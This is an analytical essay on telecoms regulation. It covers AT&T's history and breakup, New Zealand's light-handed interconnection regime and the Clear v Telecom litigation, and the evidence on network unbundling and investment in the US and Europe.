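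AT&T's own record shows that a monopolist can keep a product from buyers, just as a regulator can. Bell Laboratories developed an answering machine in 1934, and according to Schnitzer and Watzinger (2023), in *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T*, management withheld it for fear that people would use the telephone less. They add that Finland had mobile phones two years before the United States, but that is a poor example of a monopolist withholding a product, because the FCC's indecision over licences delayed the American service.

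*What 150 Years of the Telephone Teaches Us About Regulating Digital Communications* (Haigh, Rose and Sallet, 2026) calls Carterfone a clear economic success, citing increased competition and lower equipment prices after Carterfone and the breakup. This simple before-and-after comparison combines two measures taken sixteen years apart. In 1974 the Justice Department was still accusing Bell of refusing to connect other firms' equipment. Sallet also had a side in a related dispute, since he led a coalition of states in a competition case against Google.

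### The Computer Inquiries and the internet

The Computer Inquiries, a series of FCC proceedings that began in 1966, produced general rules for data services before much harm had occurred in that market, although the FCC was drawing on long experience of AT&T's conduct in telephones. The second inquiry, whose rules took effect in 1980, distinguished carrying a signal from processing it. Carrying signals remained a regulated telephone service. Anybody could sell data processing over the network without a licence, but AT&T had to do so through a separate subsidiary.

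These rules arguably made room for the commercial internet. A data company could rent ordinary telephone lines at published rates, and the telephone company could not refuse it to protect its own data business. The data company's customers dialled in through modems, which the Carterfone decision had given them the right to plug in. If the telephone company wanted to compete, its subsidiary had to use the same lines on the same terms. When internet access became a consumer business in the 1990s, thousands of small providers could reach people's homes without negotiating with the local monopoly.

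The sequence of events is consistent with the FCC's rules having helped data firms, but no study seems to have compared it with what would have happened without the rules. The closest is *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022), which compares patenting in telephone-related fields with patenting in neighbouring ones. It estimates 14.2 extra patents a year per group of fields after 1981, or 9.4 excluding software and data patents. Its percentages imply that software and data patents rose by roughly 30 per cent relative to the neighbouring fields, and all other patents by 16 per cent. A larger rise in software and data patents is what one would expect if the rules had helped data firms. But the United States also began granting software patents in 1981, and AT&T agreed to the breakup a year later, so the figures cannot isolate the effect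 of the rules.

Other policies also helped the internet grow. Many American households paid nothing extra for a long local call, and the FCC exempted data companies from the per-minute charges that long-distance carriers paid to local networks. Part of the internet grew without any such rule. Tardiff (2021), in *Ex Ante Regulation of Digital Platforms*, points out that network operators negotiated commercial terms for connecting with one another.

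The same rules also kept the telephone companies' voice mail off the market, which Hausman estimated cost over $1 billion a year. The internet is worth far more than voice mail, so even a modest contribution from the rules would outweigh that loss, but nobody has measured the contribution. The two effects may also come from different parts of the rules. Data companies needed lines on equal terms. The requirement for a separate subsidiary, which was a way of enforcing those terms, blocked voice mail. The FCC dropped that requirement in 1986, before internet access became a mass business, so equal access probably helped the internet more than separation did. Separation may still have protected the first data companies in the early 1980s, when equal terms would have been hard to enforce without it.

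### The 1984 breakup

In November 1974 the Justice Department sued again, alleging that Bell had refused to connect rival long-distance carriers and other firms' equipment, and had steered its own purchases to Western Electric. AT&T settled in January 1982, perhaps partly to escape the 1956 ban and enter the computer business. The breakup, a case of ex post enforcement against one firm, took effect on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept long-distance service, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories. Its local companies became seven independent regional firms, which had to give every long-distance carrier equal access and could not manufacture equipment.

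Watzinger and Schnitzer counted a technology group as telephone-related if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. That gave them 232 affected groups, which they compared with 6,144 others in the same 75 broader categories. Patenting in the two sets followed similar paths until 1982. From then until 1990, patenting by US inventors in the affected groups was 19.0 per cent higher than the comparison implied, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 7.0 to 31.1 per cent. The increase amounts to 1,065 patents a year, or 2.6 per cent of all patents granted to US inventors.

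Companies outside Bell produced the increase. Firms that had patented before accounted for 63 per cent of it and newcomers for 37 per cent, so established firms gained more than they had from the 1956 decree. Inventors also worked on more kinds of technology, and the number of narrow subfields with at least one new patent rose by 7.0 per cent. Research spending by telecommunications companies outside Bell rose from about 4 to about 6 per cent of sales in 1983, which suggests that they were doing more research, not just filing more patents.

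Many people had feared that the breakup would harm Bell Laboratories. To estimate what the Bell companies would have done without it, Watzinger and Schnitzer built a stand-in from the patent counts of IBM, Kodak and General Electric. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the stand-in, a drop of 24 per cent from Bell's earlier average. But on a similar comparison, they filed about 16 more patents a year in the top tenth by citations. IBM makes up 49 per cent of the first stand-in, and the government dropped its case against IBM on the day of the AT&T settlement. Part of the gap may therefore reflect IBM filing more patents once its case had ended.

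The main comparison could understate or overstate the breakup's effect. Within digital transmission, it counts error detection as affected because Bell held 45 patents there, and packet routing as unaffected because Bell held none. If the breakup also encouraged work on routing, the estimate is too low. A worldwide boom in telephone technology would make it too high. Foreign inventors' US patents did rise too, which may reflect such a boom or the opening of the American market.

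Watzinger and Schnitzer support their reading with the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911, after which they find 14.9 per cent more patenting in oil-related fields. However, they identified those fields from 1930s patents, so fields that had grown since 1911 were more likely to be included. The German Research Foundation, a public body, helped fund this study and the one on the 1956 decree.

An increase in patents does not necessarily lower telephone bills. Truth on the Market's *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020) repeats the common criticism that the settlement turned one national monopoly into seven regional ones. Tardiff, a consultant who has written with Hausman, quotes the economist Robert Crandall's judgement that the breakup brought competition to long-distance calls but that cable and wireless technology later opened the local market. The same article notes that Herbert Hovenkamp,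 a leading antitrust scholar, considers the breakup a success. The two views are compatible because the settlement made long-distance carriers and equipment makers independent of the local networks but left each local network with a single owner.

### Thirty-five years to open one market

In 1949 the government first asked a court to separate Western Electric from its captive customers, the Bell companies, and the separation took place in 1984. The market then changed quickly. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986, and the number of firms making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

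Watzinger and Schnitzer infer that an earlier breakup would have brought more innovation. The second lawsuit took seven years to reach a settlement, and at a gain of 1,065 patents a year, the wait would have meant about 7,500 fewer patents. This estimate assumes that as many capable rivals were ready in 1974 as in 1982, which is doubtful because most of the gain came from firms that already had experience. Regulators also acted before the breakup. In 1971 the FCC made Bell connect its network to MCI, a new long-distance carrier. Benton Institute's *A Lesson From the Landmark AT&T Breakup* summarises Al Kramer's argument that such regulation can prepare the ground for an antitrust case.

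The 1956 decree did little for the telephone equipment market, which the lawsuit was about, and much more for other markets. Keeping AT&T out of computers required no dismantling, because it had no large computer business to sell and no captive customers there. Opening the telephone equipment market required splitting up a company with a million employees. In the earlier model's terms, the cost of reversal, *k*, was low in computing and very high in telephones. But a ban that is easy to impose can stay in place for decades without anybody noticing what it prevents.

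After the breakup, a federal court continued to decide which businesses the regional companies could enter. Silberman (1990), writing for an appeals court, described one case as "yet another in a stream of disputes". Congress replaced the court's restrictions with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that antitrust restrictions originating in the 1956 decree had by then lasted forty years.

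## New Zealand: a telephone market without a telecoms regulator, 1989 to 2001

On 1 April 1989 New Zealand ended the legal monopoly of its state telephone company, Telecom, without creating a regulator to supervise it. Rivals that wanted to connect to Telecom's network had to negotiate, and if talks failed they could sue under general competition law. This system lasted until December 2001. It is the closest thing to a direct test of ex post enforcement in telecommunications.

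### Competition law, disclosure and a threat

New Zealanders called the system "light-handed regulation". *Uncertainty and Regulation*, by Scott and de Joux, identifies three parts. The first was the Commerce Act 1986, whose section 36 forbade a dominant firm from using its position to keep others out of a market. The second was disclosure. Telecom had to report, for example, the terms of contracts with discounts of more than 10 per cent. The third was the threat of price controls, which ministers could impose if Telecom abused its position.

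Officials had considered and rejected both a regulator like Australia's and a breakup like AT&T's. Howell's *A Pendulous Progression* (2007) explains that a regulator costs more per head in a small country, where only a few firms can operate efficiently anyway. The government therefore preferred the risk of a future abuse to the certain cost of preventing one. Feasey's *Telecommunication Regulation in NZ* (2025), a history written for the country's competition authority, starts from the opposite premise, that a privatised monopoly can exploit its customers unless regulation prevents it.

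Some advance rules remained. In September 1990 the government sold Telecom for NZ$4.25 billion to a consortium led by Bell Atlantic and Ameritech, two of the regional companies created by the AT&T breakup. The sale contract included three duties known as the Kiwi Share. Telecom could not raise residential line rentals faster than inflation unless its profits suffered unreasonably, it could not charge rural households higher line rentals than urban ones, and it had to keep offering households free local calls. New Zealand therefore tested the absence of a regulator and of advance rules on *interconnection* (the linking of two networks so that customers of one can reach customers of the other), rather than the absence of all rules.

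### Clear v Telecom

Clear Communications, whose main owners were the American carrier MCI and Bell Canada, entered the market in 1991 using the national railway's fibre-optic cable. According to Howell, Clear and Telecom agreed interconnection terms for long-distance calls with little difficulty, and within five years Clear had about a fifth of that market. They could not agree on terms for local calls, and in August 1991 Clear sued Telecom under section 36.

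Telecom wanted to set the price for local interconnection by the Baumol-Willig rule, also known as the efficient component pricing rule. The rule requires an entrant to pay the incumbent's cost of providing the connection plus the profit the incumbent loses when a customer switches. Scott's *Competition Law and Policy* gives the example of an incumbent that sells a service for $100. The incumbent spends $10 on the part an entrant would need and $30 on everything else, which leaves a profit of $60. The entrant therefore pays $70, which is the $10 cost plus the $60 in lost profit.

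An entrant that also spends $30 on everything else has total costs of $100 and cannot undercut the incumbent, but one that spends only $20 can sell at $90 and break even. The rule admits only firms that are more efficient than the incumbent, which is why economists like it. But the incumbent makes $60 on every customer, whether or not it keeps that customer, so it has little reason to lower its own price. If access cost only $10, even an entrant that was just as efficient as the incumbent could sell at $40.

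Telecom argued that it needed the lost profit to pay for serving the unprofitable households covered by the Kiwi Share. Suppose that, in the example, this duty costs $15 per customer and the other $45 of lost profit is monopoly profit. An access price of $25 would make the entrant pay its share of the duty's cost without protecting the monopoly. But setting that price would mean knowing what the duty cost, and the disclosure rules did not require Telecom to reveal that figure.

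Three courts gave three rulings:

- In 1992 the High Court accepted Telecom's pricing. It held that section 36 prohibited monopoly prices only if the firm charged them in order to restrict competition, and that recovering the cost of the Kiwi Share was a different purpose.
- In 1993 the Court of Appeal reversed this decision and held that Telecom could not include monopoly profit in the price.
- In 1994 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, found for Telecom.

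The Privy Council reasoned that a dominant firm does not "use" its dominance if a firm without it would have done the same in otherwise identical circumstances. Any firm would want compensation for lost profit, so Telecom could ask for it. The comparison is awkward because a firm without dominance would have had little monopoly profit to lose. The judges also expected Clear to compete away any monopoly profit over time. In the example above, only a more efficient entrant could begin to. If competition failed, they said, the government could still use its price controls, and section 36 should not become a "quasi-regulatory system".

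### An agreement under threat

The ruling established that Telecom's offer was lawful, but it did not give Clear a contract. A court hearing a section 36 case could judge a company's conduct but could not set better terms. Howell acknowledges that the three years of litigation also led other companies to delay entering the market.

In 1995 the Treasury and the Ministry of Commerce reviewed the system and found "no conclusive evidence" that it had failed. *Principles of Interconnection*, Economides's submission to the ministry, proposed writing principles for interconnection into law, but the government left the system as it was. Telecom then offered Clear a contract based on the 1993 Court of Appeal judgment. Clear turned the contract down, although it had accepted the judgment. The minister threatened to use his regulatory powers, and in March 1996 the companies signed a five-year agreement.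 Clear would pay 2 cents a minute for calls that ended on Telecom's network, plus 1 cent towards the Kiwi Share and the fixed costs of Telecom's local network. Telecom would pay Clear 1 cent a minute at first, rising to 2. Three more companies soon signed similar agreements.

The agreement was signed four years and seven months after the lawsuit began, and the threat of regulation seems to have contributed to it at least as much as the courts did. Supporters of the light-handed system can fairly reply that the system was designed to include that threat.

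The dispute between Clear and Telecom resumed after five months. Clear asked to change the terms, Telecom refused, and from February 1997 Clear withheld part of its payments. The courts allowed this until somebody had decided whether Telecom's cheap long-distance offers broke competition law, but nobody ever did. By mid-1999 Clear was holding back about $20 million.

Neither company seems to have foreseen how the agreement would also affect internet access. People then went online by telephoning an internet provider, and households could make these calls for free and stay connected for hours. If the provider was Clear's customer, Telecom owed Clear up to 2 cents a minute. Someone who spent an hour a day online at peak times could cost Telecom $36 a month, more than the line rental of about $30. Clear shared this income with internet providers, which cut their prices to attract more callers.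 The average monthly bill for a mid-range user fell from $150 in 1996 to $30 in 1999.

In 1999 Telecom restricted unlimited free internet calls to numbers on its own network that began with 0867. The Commerce Commission, which enforces competition law in New Zealand, announced a section 36 case the following year. The Supreme Court ruled in Telecom's favour in 2010, when hardly anybody still used dial-up internet.

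### From light-handed rules to a breakup

A new Labour-led government set up the Fletcher Inquiry in February 2000. Scott and de Joux list the complaints behind it: Telecom still had most of the market, it charged rivals well over cost, cases took too long, and many people disliked the Privy Council's reasoning. The inquiry recommended a regulator that could set cost-based prices for connection to Telecom's fixed network when negotiations failed. But according to Howell, the inquiry's own international comparison found no convincing evidence that New Zealand had done worse than other countries on retail prices, new services or the time taken to settle disputes.

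In December 2001 Parliament passed the Telecommunications Act, which created a Telecommunications Commissioner within the Commerce Commission and spread the cost of the Kiwi Share across the industry through a levy. Policy then became steadily stricter. The Commissioner advised against full unbundling, which would have made Telecom rent its bare telephone lines to rivals at regulated prices. In 2004 the government instead gave rivals regulated access to Telecom's broadband service. Telecom promised to reach 250,000 residential broadband customers by the end of 2005, a third of them through rivals, but fell short on the rivals' share.

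In 2006 Parliament ordered full unbundling and *operational separation*, which required Telecom to run its network, wholesale and retail businesses at arm's length from one another. In 2011 Telecom split itself into two companies so that its network business could bid for public money to build fibre, which left New Zealand with roughly the structure its officials had rejected in the 1980s.

Scott and de Joux report that investment rose, prices fell and choice widened after the 2006 reforms, and that New Zealand moved from 22nd to 17th in broadband use among the mostly rich countries of the OECD. The reforms may not explain all of these gains, because this is a before-and-after comparison and the government was also subsidising rural broadband in those years. Rules also did not stop Telecom from delaying. The Commerce Commission's *Telecom New Zealand Limited* (2011) records that Telecom agreed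 to pay rivals $31.6 million over its failure to give them one form of broadband access on time.

### Five countries compared

In *Interconnection disputes*, a World Bank note, Michel Kerf, Isabel Neto and Damien Geradin use the New Zealand case to argue that competition law can provide much of the regulation an open telecommunications market needs, but not all of it at first. They conclude that a newly opened market is likely to need telecoms-specific rules for a time, particularly on interconnection.

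Geradin and Kerf also wrote a book comparing New Zealand with Australia, Chile, Britain and the United States, which Williams (2003), in *Comparative Analysis of Telecommunications Regulations*, reviewed. They thought New Zealand's competition law had done a lot for competition, but that disputes over interconnection, and over customers' right to keep their number when they switched company, were hard to resolve without specific rules. Other countries had troubles of their own:

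| Country | Main approach | Geradin and Kerf's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | General competition law until 2001 | Long and uncertain court cases |
| Australia | Telecoms rules run by the competition authority | Access process "cumbersome and slow" |
| Chile | Telecoms rules from the early 1980s, alongside competition law | Strong long-distance competition |
| Britain | Detailed licence conditions and a telecoms regulator | Disappointing competition between networks at first |
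| United States | Very detailed rules and a powerful regulator | High legal costs and disputes over which authority was in charge |

These assessments do not establish which country settled disputes fastest. Geradin and Kerf most admired Australia's arrangement of placing telecoms specialists inside a general competition authority, yet they complained that it decided on access slowly. Williams, a communications lawyer, points out that they seem to assume courts take longer than regulators, which need not be true. Geradin and Kerf also chose the five countries partly because all had achieved some competition, so the comparison leaves out places where either approach failed badly.

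### Howell's defence of the light-handed system

Howell argues that critics judged the system against an ideal instead of against what regulators achieved elsewhere. The Deane Endowment Trust paid for her paper, and she thanks Roderick Deane, a former chief executive and chairman of Telecom, for his comments. But much of her evidence comes from official statistics.

Between 1991 and 2001 the price of a typical household's line rental and national calls fell by 35 per cent in New Zealand, while the OECD average, measured from 1990, fell by 17 per cent. Line rentals alone fell by 10 per cent in New Zealand, while the OECD average rose by 24 per cent. These figures exclude the hours that New Zealanders spent online without paying for the call. In January 1999 Telecom began selling broadband over telephone lines, earlier than in any other OECD country except the United States and Canada. In 2001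 its household packages were among the cheapest in the OECD, and by 2003 it could offer the service on 85 per cent of its lines, compared with about two-thirds in the United States.

The price comparison is weaker than it looks, because the indexes show how fast prices fell but not their starting level, and Howell concedes that the two indexes are not strictly comparable. Most of western Europe did not fully open its telephone markets until 1998, so prices may have fallen faster in New Zealand because it opened its market earlier, regardless of whether it had a regulator. Australia is a better comparison because it had a regulator and opened its market during the same decade as New Zealand. In 1999 New Zealand had 13 per cent more internet users per head than Australia, and its internet prices were about 30 per cent lower.

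Competition law doesn't explain much of either the cheap internet access or the early broadband. Prices fell because free local calls, combined with the 1996 agreement, gave Clear a reason to subsidise internet providers. Howell thinks Telecom built its broadband service so quickly to move internet traffic off the telephone network and stop paying Clear for it. Her evidence does support the more modest conclusion that New Zealand's consumers fared no worse overall than consumers in countries with regulators.

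Despite this early start, few New Zealanders bought broadband, and governments later cited the low numbers as a reason for stricter rules. Howell blames the free-calls duty. Dial-up cost so little that most households saw no point in paying extra for speed, and in 2003 the average dial-up account was online for more than 35 hours a month. The duty also contributed to the original lawsuit, which was partly about who should pay for the Kiwi Share. The duty plausibly explains some of the weak results, but probably not all of them, because Canada, which Howell lists among the countries with unmetered dial-up, was an early leader in broadband use.

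### Were the new regulators quicker?

Howell's most provocative claim is that the Commissioner decided cases no faster than the courts had. The dates she gives, with the end of the 0867 case from Scott and de Joux, tell a more mixed story:

| Dispute | Decided by | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Telecom's local interconnection price was lawful | Three courts | About 3 years |
| The same dispute, up to a signed agreement | The companies, under threat of regulation | 4 years 7 months |
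| The 0867 prefix | Courts | About 10 years |
| Interconnection price for Telecom and Clear's successor, 2002 | Commissioner | About 5 months to a draft |
| Terms for reselling Telecom's residential services | Commissioner | About 16 months |
| Charges for calls to mobile phones | Commissioner and ministers | 3 years |

Howell compares the three-year mobile case with the three years of Clear v Telecom. But a minister twice rejected the Commissioner's recommendations in the mobile case, so the regulator's own procedure does not account for all of the delay. The 2002 interconnection case is a much closer match to Clear v Telecom, because it concerned the same subject and the same two networks. The Commissioner had a draft price of 1.13 cents a minute within about five months and backdated it to 1 June, so the entrant lost less by waiting. However, the Commissioner had an easier job than the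 judges, because the two sides had ten years' experience of the problem by then and settled most of it themselves.

Howell's claim about the number of cases is better supported. After 1996 other companies copied Clear's agreement, whereas after 2001 nearly every company asked the Commissioner for its own ruling, and most rulings lasted only a year. A company that signed a private deal gave up the right to a regulated one, so it made sense to apply first. The 2000 inquiry had expected the regulator to cost $1.5 million a year, but by 2004–05 it was spending $3.7 million. The Commissioner also took until March 2005 to settle how much each company owed towards the Kiwi Share for the year ending June 2003, so companies had to set prices without knowing one of their costs.

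She adds that under the old system companies could compete while they argued in court, whereas under the new one an entrant had to wait for a ruling before it could sell the service. Clear could compete during the payments dispute after 1997, when it already had a contract, but not in local calls before 1996, when it had none. Howell also believes that access to Telecom's network discouraged rivals from building their own, but other countries offer better evidence on that question.

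New Zealand began regulating mobile termination charges in 2010, six years after the Commissioner opened the case. More than 15 years later, in March 2026, the Commerce Commission recommended ending the regulation because the market had become competitive enough, according to MLex's *New Zealand regulator proposes ending mobile-termination services regulation* (2026).

### Did the law fail, or the judges?

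Scott thinks competition law could have dealt with refusals of access if the courts had interpreted it better. When Parliament passed the Commerce Act in 1986, American courts sometimes made a monopolist share a facility that rivals needed and could not duplicate. In 1989 Australia's highest court found a steelmaker liable for refusing to supply a competitor, under a law very like section 36 of the Commerce Act. Economists could sit alongside New Zealand's High Court judges. But after the Privy Council's ruling, Scott argues, the judges relied on dictionary meanings, ignored foreign cases and stopped developing the law. Australian judges applied a similar test and still found a refusal of access unlawful.

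Scott's best evidence is a later case, Data Tails, about the prices Telecom charged rivals for data links. In 2009 the High Court used the Baumol-Willig rule against Telecom, as a limit on what it could charge. The judges had to decide which costs to count and how to treat bundled services, as a price regulator would, and Scott takes this as proof that courts could have handled such disputes all along.

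The case is less encouraging about speed. The Commerce Commission began investigating in May 1999, spent nearly three years getting expert advice and did not file its claim until March 2004. Scott calls this "disgraceful" and blames the Commission, not the courts, though which of them was slow makes little difference to customers.

Clarke (2011), in the law dissertation *The Devil We Knew?*, argues more charitably that the judges were cautious because they understood the practical limits of what a court can do in a complex industry. The events of 1995 support him. Telecom offered terms based on the judgment Clear had won, but the companies still could not agree on how to treat calls in each direction. A stricter reading of section 36 would have ruled out Telecom's first price, but someone would still have had to set the next one. Scott may be right that the Privy Council's test let dominant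 firms off too lightly, but a better test would not necessarily have produced a contract much sooner.

New Zealand's experience therefore supports a narrow case for early rules. Telecom and Clear agreed on long-distance interconnection without a regulator, and prices fell. But they needed somebody to set a price for local interconnection, and section 36 gave the courts no practical way to do it. Nobody seems to have estimated what the delay cost consumers. The Kiwi Share probably limited the loss for households, because it capped their line rentals and gave them free local calls throughout the dispute, but businesses had no such protection.

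## Network-sharing and net neutrality rules for broadband

For twelve years New Zealand had no official who could set the price of connecting to Telecom's network. In the United States, by contrast, the Telecommunications Act of 1996 required local telephone companies to unbundle their networks, renting parts of them to competitors at regulated prices. The European Union imposed a similar duty on its former monopolies in 2000. Both duties applied without proof that a company had done something wrong.

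Researchers in America and Europe have argued for more than twenty years over whether renting network access discourages competitors from building their own networks, as Howell believed it had in New Zealand.

### What competitors could rent

The American rules came late for telephone calls, after the Bell companies had held local monopolies for most of a century, but early for broadband, when telephone companies were only beginning to sell DSL (digital subscriber line). DSL sends data over high frequencies on the same copper wires that carry calls.

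Under the Act, a new competitor could build its own network, resell the incumbent's finished service at a discount, or rent individual pieces of the incumbent's network, such as the *local loop*, the wire between a customer's home and the telephone exchange. The FCC told state regulators to base the rent on forward-looking cost, which is roughly what an efficient company would pay to provide the piece today. According to Hausman and Sidak (2005), in *Did Mandatory Unbundling Achieve Its Purpose?*, incumbents had to rent out almost every part of their networks. Many competitors rented the wire and the switching equipment together, so they could sell telephone service while owning very little. Between 2000 and mid-2002, rented lines increased from 1.5 million to 11.5 million, while resold lines fell from almost 5.4 million to under 3.5 million.

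The Bell companies won permission to sell long-distance calls state by state, in return for opening their networks to competitors. By May 2004 they had it in 48 states. Hausman and Sidak found in earlier work that customers saved 8 to 11 per cent on their monthly long-distance bills where a Bell company entered, so people in states approved later paid higher bills while they waited. But competitors also gained more local customers in the approved states, which suggests that the Bell companies did open their networks to get permission.

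In 1999 the FCC extended the duty to *line sharing*, which let a broadband company rent just the high frequencies on a wire while the incumbent kept selling calls over the same wire. Most states set the rent at about zero. In May 2002 an appeals court threw the rule out because the FCC had given too little weight to competition from cable companies, and in 2003 the FCC decided not to bring it back. Its chairman, Michael Powell, disagreed with that decision because he thought competition over shared lines would have pushed the incumbents to build fibre. Competitors could still rent a whole copper wire and sell broadband on it, but they had no right to use the incumbents' new fibre lines to homes. In 2004 the same court rejected the main rules for telephone service. AT&T and MCI, the largest competitors, then withdrew from the residential market.

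Europe kept its network-sharing rules. Competitors could resell the incumbent's service or buy *bitstream* access, in which the incumbent runs the connection and the competitor sells it under its own name. Competitors could also rent the bare wire and install their own equipment in the incumbent's exchange. The EU later extended access duties to the incumbents' fibre networks, but cable companies did not have to share theirs.

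### The ladder of investment

In 2003 the economists Martin Cave and Ingo Vogelsang set out the main argument for sharing as a path to competition. A new company starts by renting parts of an existing network, because it cannot afford to build its own before it has customers. As it gains customers and learns what they want, it replaces the rented parts with its own, starting with those that are cheapest to copy. Regulators can speed this up by raising the rent. Europeans call this process the *ladder of investment*, and it ends when several companies own complete networks and the sharing rule is no longer needed.

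Critics reply that a sharing rule leaves the incumbent with the whole risk of building. Suppose a company is considering a new line that costs 100. The line will earn 150 if demand is strong and 70 if it is weak, and both are equally likely. The expected income is 110, so the company builds. Now suppose a regulator lets competitors rent the line for what it cost, 100. If demand is weak, nobody rents it and the company loses 30. If demand is strong, competitors rent it for 100 and the company only breaks even. Its expected income falls to 85, so it does not build, even though the rent covers the full cost of the line. A rent of 130 when demand is strong would solve the problem by raising the expected income to 100, the cost of the line. But the regulator would have to know the odds in advance, and once demand proved strong, a rent of 130 for a line that cost 100 would look like overcharging.

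This objection is much stronger for fibre than for copper. The incumbents had laid most of their copper decades earlier, often as protected monopolies, so a low rent could not have deterred that investment.

American companies mostly failed to move from renting lines to building their own networks. Hausman and Sidak report that rented lines made up 23.9 per cent of competitors' lines at the end of 1999 and 58.5 per cent in June 2003. They also followed 17 competitors through 2000 and found that only about a quarter increased the share of lines on their own equipment. This second test is weak because it covers three quarters of a single year, which is hardly long enough to build a network. The average share rose by 2.93 percentage points in the second half of the year, and more than half of that increase came from one company that had merged with another.

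British companies did climb, but only part of the way. Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2014), in *Unbundling the incumbent*, give each type of supplier's share of broadband customers:

| Supplier | End of 2005 | End of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| BT, the incumbent | 26.0% | 24.7% |
| Competitors using BT's bitstream | 41.0% | 15.3% |
| Competitors with equipment in BT's exchanges | 2.2% | 37.7% |
| Cable | 30.8% | 22.4% |

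Entering an exchange cost a competitor around £100,000. By the end of 2009 competitors had entered 2,011 exchanges, with an average of 3.31 competitors in each, which implies they had invested roughly £670 million in total. But they had not replaced BT's wires, and the cable network had not expanded since the 1990s.

Japan was another partial success. *Whence Competition in Network Industries?* (Wallsten, 2007) describes how Softbank used rented copper lines to win nearly 40 per cent of the country's DSL market. Fibre cost about $40 a month to rent, compared with $15 for copper, and when customers began moving to fibre, companies with their own lines supplied almost all the connections. Vogelsang himself later called the lack of competing networks in Europe a "natural outcome of the economics of fixed broadband access". The European Commission's 2016 review of its telecoms rules did not mention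 the ladder.

Sharing can still be worthwhile even if no entrant ever builds its own network. Digging two sets of trenches in every street is expensive, and companies can compete on equipment, service and price over one set. But the sharing rule then has no natural end, so its supporters can no longer present it as temporary.

### What customers gained

Economides, Seim and Viard (2008), in *Quantifying the benefits of entry into local phone service*, studied the telephone bills of New York State households from September 1999 to March 2003. AT&T and MCI were selling local calls there over lines rented from Verizon, the incumbent. The researchers estimated how much households valued each calling plan from the plans they chose and the calls they made. They then calculated how much worse off these households would have been with only Verizon's plans.

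Customers of the two entrants gained the equivalent of $2.33 a month, or 6.2 per cent of their bill. Averaged over all households, including those that stayed with Verizon, the gain was $0.83 a month, or about $10 a year. More of the gain came from new types of plan and differences between the companies than from lower prices. In New York City, for instance, AT&T and MCI offered unlimited local calls for a fixed fee, which Verizon did not do until after the study period. Heavy callers, who on average had lower incomes, gained most.

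The estimate counts only the benefit to customers, not any loss to Verizon or any effect on what Verizon built. It holds Verizon's own prices fixed because the state regulated them. The gain also depended on the rule, because AT&T and MCI had built no local network that could have kept the competition going. They stopped accepting new customers after the 2004 ruling.

Nardotto and colleagues studied how competitors' entry affected broadband take-up, using quarterly figures for BT's 5,587 local exchanges from the end of 2005 to the end of 2009. Their main estimates cover about 4,265 exchanges in England and Wales, where they could estimate local incomes. Competitors entered the busiest exchanges first, so simply comparing exchanges with and without competitors would have overstated the effect of entry. The researchers therefore compared the change in take-up at each exchange after a competitor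 arrived with the change over the same months at exchanges without one.

The arrival of a competitor at first raised broadband take-up by 2.5 percentage points, but the effect shrank by about 0.4 points a quarter and eventually became negative. A separate estimate, which accounts for competitors choosing where to enter, puts the effect at +1.7 points in late 2007 and −4.2 points in late 2009. Nardotto and colleagues conclude that competitors led people to get broadband sooner but did not increase the number who eventually got it.

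Connection speed improved more clearly. In more than 900,000 speed tests from 2009, competitors that used their own equipment provided connections 18.6 per cent faster than BT's, after allowing for distance from the exchange and time of day. Competitors that relied on BT's bitstream were 16.9 per cent slower than BT. Speeds varied widely among the competitors with their own equipment. O2 was 66 per cent faster than BT, while two of the four main competitors were only slightly faster. BT did not raise its own speeds where competitors arrived.

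These figures probably understate what sharing did for take-up. Exchanges without a competitor's equipment still had bitstream competition at regulated prices, so the study compares deep sharing with shallow sharing, not with no sharing. BT also charged the same prices nationwide. If competition in London made it cut prices, village customers benefited too, and the comparison would miss that gain. The study had no price data, so it could not calculate an overall benefit. A research chair sponsored by Orange helped fund the work. Orange had interests on both sides, since it competed over BT's lines in Britain and owned the incumbent's network in France.

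A French study by David Sraer, based on work for the telecoms regulator, found that across 1,500 exchanges, the arrival of one competitor raised broadband take-up by 1.1 per cent in the short term and 5.9 per cent in the medium term. But its data come from 2006, before the French market had matured, and the British gain disappeared only as the market there neared maturity.

### What happened to investment

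Hazlett and Caliskan (2008), in *Natural Experiments in U.S. Broadband Regulation*, treat the end of line sharing as a natural experiment. They project DSL's pre-2003 growth trend and compare it with actual subscriptions. By the end of 2006, DSL had about 65 per cent more subscribers than the trend predicted, a difference of eight to ten million households. These figures imply a predicted total of 12 to 15 million subscribers and an actual total of 20 to 25 million.

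The main difficulty with the trend is that new products usually spread slowly at first and then much faster, so a straight line through the early years will fall short of later sales even if no rule changes. The *Memorandum Describing Intended Updates to the Final Report* (Berkman Center, Harvard, 2009) criticises the study for ignoring this pattern and for misdescribing the legal change. That change was incomplete, because competitors could still rent whole copper wires. The incumbents had also made new investment conditional on repeal of the sharing rules, which gave them a reason to hold back until they had won. Some of the growth after 2003 may therefore be postponed investment, which a study of this kind would count as a benefit of repeal. Hazlett had given evidence for Verizon in an FCC proceeding on unbundling prices in 2003.

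Verizon built fibre to homes after the change, but two other large incumbents, SBC and BellSouth, scaled back their promises to do so and ran fibre only to the neighbourhood, with copper for the rest of the connection.

The best-known European estimate of lost investment comes from Grajek and Röller's *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (2012). Deutsche Telekom, Germany's incumbent, supported the study financially and supported the assembly of its data. The data cover more than 70 operators in 20 EU countries over ten years. Grajek and Röller scored each country on how many legal measures it had for giving competitors access to networks, and compared the scores with the value of the companies' network assets.

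A simple comparison showed no significant effect of regulation on investment. Grajek and Röller argue that this comparison misses an effect because regulators also respond to investment. If they tighten the rules where an incumbent has built a lot, strict rules and large networks will appear together even if the rules discourage building. To correct for this, Grajek and Röller used the part of each country's regulation that they could predict from outside factors, such as the rules in similar countries and the governing parties' manifestos. They estimated that a tightening like the one in western European countries between 1997 and 2002 reduced incumbents' networks by 47 per cent in the long run and increased competitors' networks by 96 per cent. Since competitors were much smaller, the total fell by €16.4 billion, or almost 23 per cent.

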